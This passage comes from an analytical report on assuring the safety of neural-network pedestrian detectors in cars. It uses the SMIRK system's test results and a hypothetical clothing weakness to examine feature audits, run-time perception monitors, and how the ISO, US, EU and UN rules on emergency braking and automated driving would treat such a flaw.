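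**Stage 6, deployment,** tests the component inside the whole system. The team ran 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with basic shapes, then repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK braked for the pedestrians and never for a shape. In the original 25 scenarios it hit two pedestrians who started very close to the car. In one collision, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit her at 15.99 metres per second after starting at 16. Even half a second of hard braking would have slowed the car far more, and the paper does not explain why it barely slowed.

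### The construction worker

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but their results don't fully support this. One requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but the test used a limit of 3%. The result was 2.3%, which meets the test's limit but not the requirement's. One of the limits may be a misprint, but the team should not count the requirement as met in the safety case until they have settled which one applies.

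A second problem is that the misses added by the autoencoder mostly involved one pedestrian figure. Within 80 metres, the autoencoder removed 307 false positives but added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres. The construction worker accounted for 2,546 of these misses, the child for 203 and the woman for 13.

The paper doesn't give the worker's miss rate within 50 metres, but its other numbers allow a close estimate. The complete component missed pedestrians in 2,927 frames at this distance. The child accounted for 249 of them and the woman for at most 87, which leaves about 2,590 for the worker. All three figures went through the same scenarios, so each appeared in roughly 29,000 frames. The worker's miss rate was therefore about 9%, above the limit of 7%, although the average for all three figures was 3.2%.

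Borg and colleagues checked only one group separately, children, who had the most misses overall. But nearly all of these misses happened when the child was more than 80 metres away, outside the range that the requirements cover.

A miss rate of 9% per frame could be serious because SMIRK never reconsiders a rejected object, so one rejection just before braking should begin could prevent braking altogether. The system tests included the worker in four scenarios, each run twice, and SMIRK braked all eight times. But if the autoencoder blocked braking in 9% of encounters with him, SMIRK would still have a 47% chance of passing all eight tests.

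His clothes are the most plausible cause, since the autoencoder was trained only on casual and business wear. It may also have reacted to something else about the figure, such as its outline, but the team did not test this. Workwear also caused failures in ADAC's tests of real cars, but the similarity is not evidence of a common cause.

### Where a feature audit would enter

A feature audit could have influenced SMIRK's data requirements. The team found that the detector could not properly tell people from basic shapes until the training data included images of cylinders. Without the cylinders, every object on the simulated road was a pedestrian, so a detector could succeed by the shortcut of reporting anything that stood out from the scenery. An auditor who suspected this could require the training data to include many kinds of upright objects, in the same places and at the same sizes as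 people. Only 0.23% of the final development images showed a cylinder, and the detector still mistook other shapes for people.

During verification, the auditor could render the worker's 616 scenarios again with the same body in casual clothes. If the extra misses disappeared, the clothes would be the cause, and the developers would know to add more kinds of clothing to the autoencoder's training data.

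All three data sets show the same kind of road through green fields, so the detector may depend on the contrast between a person and grass. This would do no harm under SMIRK's operating conditions. But if an audit found such a dependence, a developer who wanted to extend those conditions to villages would have a reason not to reuse the existing miss rates.

### An example claim

The claim below is an illustration, not part of SMIRK's safety case. In this kind of argument, a rebuttal is a circumstance that would defeat the claim.

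| Part of the argument | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Claim | Changing a pedestrian's casual clothes to workwear raises the miss rate within 50 m by less than 1 percentage point. |
| Evidence | Results from the detector and autoencoder on 2,000 independent pairs of simulated scenes that differ only in the clothes |
| Rebuttal | Simulated fabric may look different from real workwear, so the result may not hold on real roads. |
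| Acceptance threshold | The upper 95% confidence limit for the increase is below 1 percentage point. |

Suppose that after the change of clothes, the component misses 24 pedestrians it had detected before and detects 18 it had missed. The miss rate rises by 0.3 percentage points, with an upper confidence limit of about 0.8, so the claim passes. If it instead misses 30 and gains 20, the rise is still only 0.5 points, but the upper limit is about 1.1, so the claim fails. The developer would then need more pairs or a better component.

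The claim also needs the absolute limit of 7%, because a component that missed half of all pedestrians in both outfits would otherwise pass. The pairs would have to include many bodies and kinds of workwear, whereas SMIRK's simulator has only one construction worker. The rebuttal does not affect a claim about the simulator, but a developer of a real car would have to answer it with photographs or track tests.

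### The dispute over explanations as evidence

The example relies on measured changes in output. Researchers disagree about whether insight into how a network works should count as well.

Engineers at the car supplier Bosch include a lack of such insight in their lists of safety concerns. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) gives an early list. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) expands an original nine concerns to fourteen. It defines a safety concern, in the terms of ISO 21448, as a source of functional insufficiencies, and its list includes biased data, brittleness and reliance on average metrics. SMIRK's worker illustrates several of these concerns, because the training data contained no workwear and an average concealed the result.

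Abrecht and colleagues also list incomprehensibility. They argue that if nobody understands how a network reaches its output, developers can do little more than test it statistically, which limits the safety argument.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) go further in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, treating readable explanations of a detector's failures as evidence for a safety case. Feifel similarly cites separation scores for body parts as evidence in a safety argument.

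The opposing view is that only measured performance under stated conditions counts as evidence, and that explanations merely help engineers find faults. Hawkins and colleagues come close to this view in AMLAS. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the safety requirements in AMLAS as always based on performance and robustness. AMLAS does always call for requirements of both kinds, but it also permits an interpretability requirement if the developer can clearly link it to a safety outcome.

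In practice, SMIRK's safety case largely follows the performance view. Neither network's output comes with an explanation, and the evidence about the networks is mainly test results. But Borg and colleagues do value interpretability, in the argument as well as the model. For example, they chose a simple IoU measure partly so that assessors could understand the results.

The construction worker example supports relying on measured performance, because a separate miss rate for each figure is enough to reveal the problem. The cylinder example counts against it, because if nobody had suspected that the detector would accept any object, the team might have tested it only on people and empty roads, where it would have done very well.

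The disagreement largely depends on whether developers can state the test conditions completely. Abrecht and colleagues argue that this is impossible because the possible combinations of light, texture and appearance are practically infinite. If so, developers need a reason to expect similar performance in combinations they haven't tested. Evidence that the detector depends on body shape and not on clothing would provide one, but only if it came from changing these properties and measuring the output. A paired test should therefore satisfy both sides, while a heat map or a separation score alone should not.

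### Monitoring the detector on the road

Since no set of tests covers every situation, developers can add a run-time monitor, which checks during driving whether the car's perception is reliable. SMIRK's autoencoder is one such monitor, and Salvi, Trapp and Weiss built another that outputs readable reasons for its decisions.

Their monitor describes each image by its weather, scene type, time of day and visual quality, including brightness and contrast. It groups similar conditions around typical examples. For each group, it learns a rule that predicts whether the detector will miss something. The team trained it on 6,127 images from the driving dataset BDD100K, using a larger YOLOv5 detector. It formed ten groups and marked two as unreliable, one of them clear nights on city streets with poor visibility. The team excluded both from the permitted operating conditions and tested the monitor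 on the remaining validation images.

The rules are easy to read, but the monitor added little safety. The detector missed something in about 41% of the test images, and the monitor raised an alarm in only about 4% of those. Its alarms were right 55% of the time, somewhat better than chance.

The team also separately counted hazardous misses, in which the detector overlooked a stopped car ahead. The monitor caught none of the roughly dozen cases. Its main advantage was that it rarely interrupted driving without cause. The abstract nevertheless claims that the monitor increased safety more than others did. A dozen cases are too few to rank monitors reliably, and the study did not test missed pedestrians.

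The safety case that Salvi and colleagues built from these rules also shows why readable conditions are not enough. They estimate a hazardous miss in about 0.05% of frames, or roughly one every three minutes at ten frames per second. They deliberately made the estimate pessimistic by counting every miss as a crash, although a crash would take 14 consecutive misses. Even so, a developer would need a much lower figure before using the case to justify driving.

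Monitors are particularly likely to miss errors caused by shortcuts. Suppose a detector has learned to associate pedestrians with pavement and gives a woman on a motorway verge a confidence of 0.02. A monitor that flags doubtful detections has nothing to examine, because the detector has scored a pedestrian as very unlikely. A monitor that flags unfamiliar images may accept this one, because the woman, the road and the grass are each familiar on their own. A monitor like the one by Salvi and colleagues would approve the conditions if the weather and light were good.

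Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence and that familiar input is not always safe. They recommend judging monitors by how many wrong predictions they catch, not by how well they recognise unfamiliar data. To test whether a monitor catches errors caused by shortcuts, an auditor could run it on the edited or rendered scenes in which the detector failed and count the alarms.

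A monitor that uses different evidence has a better chance of catching a pedestrian the camera misses. SMIRK's radar would still report an object on the motorway verge if it were on a collision course. But SMIRK consults its autoencoder and rules only after the camera has found a pedestrian, so they can reject a detection but can't add one the camera missed. Braking hard for every object the radar reports would avoid this problem but cause many needless stops. Ferreira and colleagues consider such a rule too conservative for emergency braking.

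When the autoencoder rejects an object, SMIRK doesn't brake and leaves the decision to the driver. This is defensible in a driver assistance system if the driver is paying attention. A driverless car would need another response, such as slowing down until a second sensor had identified the object.

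## What vehicle safety standards and laws require

The SMIRK team could choose most of its own limits because the system runs only in a simulator. A company that sells cars must obey vehicle laws and usually follows industry standards too. A hypothetical finding helps show whether these rules would uncover a weakness like SMIRK's trouble with the construction worker.

Suppose a carmaker's engineers render pairs of night scenes that differ only in the pedestrian's trousers. Their detector misses 4% of people in plain trousers and 30% of people with reflective strips low on the legs. These numbers are invented, but ADAC suspects that low strips cause failures in real cars. The table shows whether each set of rules would require the company to look for this weakness, record it, fix it or report it to an authority.

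| Rules | Look for it | Record it | Fix it | Report it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | No, since nothing is faulty | No | No | No |
| ISO 21448 | Yes, in general terms | Yes | Until the risk is acceptable | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes, in general terms | Yes | Until the risk is acceptable | No |
| UL 4600 | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in the safety case | Fix it or justify it | No |
| EU duty to fit pedestrian AEB | No | No | Only if the car fails an approval test | No |
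| US standard FMVSS 127 | Only if a test includes such strips | No | Only if the car fails a test | No |
| Euro NCAP ratings | No | No | No | No |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in the safety case | If the risk is unreasonable | If it leads to a reportable event |
| EU AI Act | No direct duty | No direct duty | No direct duty | No direct duty |

Separate EU and US laws require manufacturers to report and fix serious safety defects in cars they have sold. Lawyers could argue over whether this weakness is a defect, because no manufacturer promises that its automatic emergency braking will work for every pedestrian.

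### Faults, insufficiencies and safety cases

An industry standard binds a company only if a law or contract refers to it, or if the company claims to comply with it. ISO standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. For each hazardous event, engineers rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in that situation and how easily somebody could prevent the harm. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with stricter rules for development and testing at higher levels. A failure to brake for a pedestrian at night might get the highest rating for severity and the second-highest for exposure. It would then be level C if drivers would find the collision hard to prevent, or level B if they could normally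 prevent it.

These rules apply if a loose connector cuts off the camera. The low strips could lead to the same collision, but the rules don't cover them because the detector is working as its developers designed it.

ISO 21448 fills this gap. In its terms, the detector's sensitivity to low strips is a functional insufficiency, and a person wearing them is a triggering condition. Developers have to search for such conditions, assess the risk, reduce it where necessary and watch for new conditions after release. However, they can largely choose their own search methods, so a company could comply without testing trousers if its assessors accepted that the search was thorough enough.

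Two further documents deal more directly with machine learning. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, compare how existing standards treat five limitations of neural networks: poor generalisation, inefficiency, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. They consider ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less consensus than a full ISO standard.)

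According to the review, ISO/PAS 8800 recommends redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation, which means adding altered or artificial examples to the training data. Augmentation would be a sensible response to the low strips, but only after somebody had noticed the problem. The review's text lists explainability among the limitations that ISO/PAS 8800 addresses, but its comparison table leaves that entry blank, so the review is poor evidence that ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to explain what a detector relies on.

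UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. Pavlitska and colleagues say that it covers all five limitations and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. Its provisions range from mandatory to recommended, so it can cover explainability without requiring a particular kind of explanation. Engineers who knew about the 30% miss rate would have to address it in the safety case. They could retrain the detector, add a sensor that doesn't depend on the camera or keep the vehicle away from roadworks at night.

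### Rating the limitations of neural networks

Pavlitska and colleagues also published their own risk assessment in April 2026, covering a camera-based perception system in a car that drives itself at least some of the time. They combined the hazard analysis from ISO 26262, which covers accidental harm, with the threat analysis from ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in cars. The threat analysis rates how much damage an attacker could do and how feasible the attack is.

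| Limitation | Example of a hazard | Risk from attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | The car misses an object in unfamiliar conditions | High |
| Inefficiency | Perception is too slow for the car to brake in time | Medium or low |
| Lack of explainability | Developers can't find a failure before it happens on the road | Medium |
| Implausible outputs | A false obstacle triggers a wrong manoeuvre | Medium |
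| Lack of robustness | A manipulated object causes a crash | High |

The low strips belong in the first row, where the researchers' goal is reliable detection in varied and previously unseen situations. To achieve it, they suggest data augmentation, retraining, uncertainty estimates and checks for unfamiliar input. A feature audit fits better in the third row, where the goal is to monitor perception failures and trace their causes. The researchers don't consider a lack of explainability directly hazardous. That seems right, because the missed detection endangers the person in the road, and an explanation helps only if it leads somebody to prevent such failures.

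The ratings are weak evidence of how large these risks are. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on their own judgement, without incident data or a panel of experts. They also assume that a driver might regain control after a false obstacle, but for manipulated objects they assume a highly automated car with no driver to take over. Part of the difference between the two hazards' ratings therefore comes from these assumptions and not from the neural network.

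ISO 26262's analysis is also mismatched to the problem because it was made for malfunctions. It rates what happens to the vehicle, whatever the cause, so failing to brake for a road worker is equally severe whether the detector generalises poorly or an attacker has put a sticker on the worker's jacket. The paper is useful as a checklist of things that could go wrong, but a manufacturer would still have to rate specific situations on specific roads.

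### Compulsory emergency braking

Since 7 July 2026, every newly registered car in the EU has needed automatic emergency braking (AEB) that reacts to pedestrians and cyclists. Auto.cz's *Všechna nová auta musí nově hlídat chodce. Často zbytečně zašlápnou brzdu* attributes this requirement to the second phase of the EU's General Safety Regulation and also lists UN Regulation No. 152, which covers AEB in cars. The original version of Regulation 152 tests pedestrian braking in daylight, so it would not reveal a weakness that appears only under headlamp light.

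The Czech magazine's journalists complain of the opposite problem, that cars brake hard for pedestrians who don't intend to step into the road. They believe manufacturers made the systems more sensitive to avoid failing approval tests. That incentive is plausible, but the evidence is anecdotal, because the journalists drive dozens of new cars a year but give no counts. Greater sensitivity might also help a car detect somebody with low strips, but the detector would still depend on clothing.

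The US rule is more demanding but does not yet apply. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 in May 2024. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, it requires cars to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake automatically for them at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), and to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). Testing in darkness at least involves the headlamps, but it would reveal the trouser problem only if the dummy wore such strips.

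NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) set the compliance deadline at 1 September 2029 for most manufacturers and a year later for small ones. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal, although some trade publications presented the extension as final.

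NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, argued that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests of 2025-model cars for the agency's rating programme, AEB struggled at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. NHTSA had earlier estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The main manufacturers' association has sued to block the rule. One of its central objections is to the requirement that cars stop for other vehicles at 62 mph, but the extension would also delay the pedestrian requirements.

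According to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, the proposal would also add procedures for checking that AEB can detect a malfunction and alert the driver. This check would not help the person in reflective trousers, because a detector with this weakness would register no malfunction.

Regulators can still act on problems that the official tests leave out. Land Line's *NHTSA* describes an investigation the agency opened in May 2023 after 18 complaints that Freightliner trucks had braked for no reason. Missed pedestrians are less likely to produce complaints, because a driver who brakes for a road worker in time may never learn that the AEB would not have braked.

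Consumer ratings are voluntary and can change faster than laws. Euro NCAP already tests pedestrian braking at night and, according to Auto.cz, greatly widened the range of situations it tests in 2026. The dummy's clothes still don't vary, so a car could score very well and still miss people with low strips.

### Rules for automated driving

The UN has developed two sets of rules for self-driving vehicles. One is a UN Regulation for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own cars. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the rules do not cover assisted driving, so automatic emergency braking (AEB) in an ordinary car falls outside them.

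The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body responsible, adopted the Global Technical Regulation on 24 June 2026, but each country still decides whether to write it into national law. The UN Regulation is not yet in force. According to the official notification of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027.

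Both texts depart from the usual fixed tests. Minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from a service that tracks vehicle regulations, record that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. Two law firms' summaries appear to disagree about this approach. Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026) calls it performance-based, while Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts it with explicit performance metrics. Both descriptions fit, because the rules set a standard of performance but leave the manufacturer to work out how to show that the vehicle meets it.

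That standard is the driving of a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. It would be hard to meet for pedestrians wearing low strips, since reflective clothing helps human drivers see people from far away. But much depends on whether the comparison uses an average. If 1% of pedestrians wear low strips, they raise the detector's overall miss rate only from 4% to 4.26%. The weakness would barely show in a safety case based on that average, but it would have to be addressed in one that compared the car with a human driver around roadworks at night.

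The engineers' rendered scenes could serve as evidence if they met the UN rules on simulation, which UN News (2026) reports require test environments, including virtual ones, to satisfy strict credibility criteria. A renderer that made reflective strips look like white cloth should fail these criteria. Draft guidance from May 2026, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), explains how to assess simulations and safety cases but adds no obligations.

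After approval, manufacturers have to monitor their vehicles and report serious events. It is less clear whether they would have to report an audit finding that had not yet led to such an event. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission suggested in October 2026 also requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, though this is so far only a candidate amendment. Such a plan would be useful in the case of the low strips, because every car running the same detector would miss the same road worker.

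In the US, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) invited comments on the draft but created no domestic duty. The agency is separately updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, and the new version may include a chapter on safety cases. The EU already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

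Pavlitska and colleagues also cite the EU AI Act, which they say requires transparency, robustness and human oversight in high-risk uses such as automated driving. This is misleading for cars, because Article 2(2) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts AI in vehicles under EU type approval from most of the requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The Act might therefore lead to a duty to examine detectors in future, but it doesn't impose one on carmakers directly.

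### Whether the law should require feature audits

One reason to make audits compulsory is that a fixed test can miss a lot, as ADAC's results with workwear showed. Adding workwear to an official test would help, but legal tests change slowly. The US Congress ordered an AEB standard in November 2021, and if NHTSA adopts the extension, most manufacturers will not have to comply until almost ten years after that order. A company required to examine its own detector could find the next such weakness much sooner.

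Existing rules can also discourage companies from looking for problems. A company that discovers the problem with low strips has to address it in its safety case and may have to recall cars, while a competitor that never tests trousers has nothing to record. The general duty to search in ISO 21448 only partly corrects this, since the company decides how hard to look. A compulsory audit with a minimum list of clothes, poses and backgrounds would make it harder for companies to avoid finding such problems.

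Opponents can point out that many audit methods are immature. Heat maps can highlight the pedestrian even when the detector depends on the colour of a coat. A company could also train its network to score well on an internal measure, as Feifel did with the separation of body parts, without making it detect more people. If the law required a good score, developers would have a strong reason to do this.

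Results would also be difficult to compare, because nobody has agreed on a procedure for feature audits. One manufacturer might report that low strips raise the miss rate by 4 points and another that they raise it by 10, when the difference comes from their rendering software. A regulator who wanted to ban the second car would need a procedure that others could repeat. Even ordinary track tests have this problem. In 2025, NHTSA postponed adding pedestrian AEB to its star ratings until the 2027 model year, after manufacturers complained that it had not published the test procedures, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*.

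A detailed law could also become outdated. Rules about how a detector uses heads and legs would be hard to apply to a planner that never draws a box around a pedestrian. AAMVA (2026), which represents North American motor vehicle administrators, supports the UN draft's focus on performance over prescriptive requirements. A performance test works for any design because it measures whether the car stops.

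Choosing the dummy's clothes at random would make such tests less predictable, but rare weaknesses would still be hard to find. If 5% of the outfits in the pool caused a car to fail, ten random outfits would have a 40% chance of including at least one that did. A 90% chance would require 45 outfits, each tested in several runs. An audit could save a regulator a great deal of track time by first screening thousands of combinations in software.

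The objections are convincing against a law that requires heat maps or internal scores, but much weaker against one that requires paired tests. A regulator could specify the properties, the number of pairs and the control edits, then repeat some comparisons on a track with real clothes. If a company reported no effect from low strips and its car then hit the dummy, the regulator would have good reason to distrust the company's other simulated results.

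The UN rules would be a natural place for such a requirement because they already depend on safety cases and credible simulations. Introducing it for ordinary AEB would be harder, because approval depends on fixed tests and many manufacturers buy the detector from a supplier. For those cars, adding a few randomly chosen outfits to the Euro NCAP night tests would be a more realistic start.
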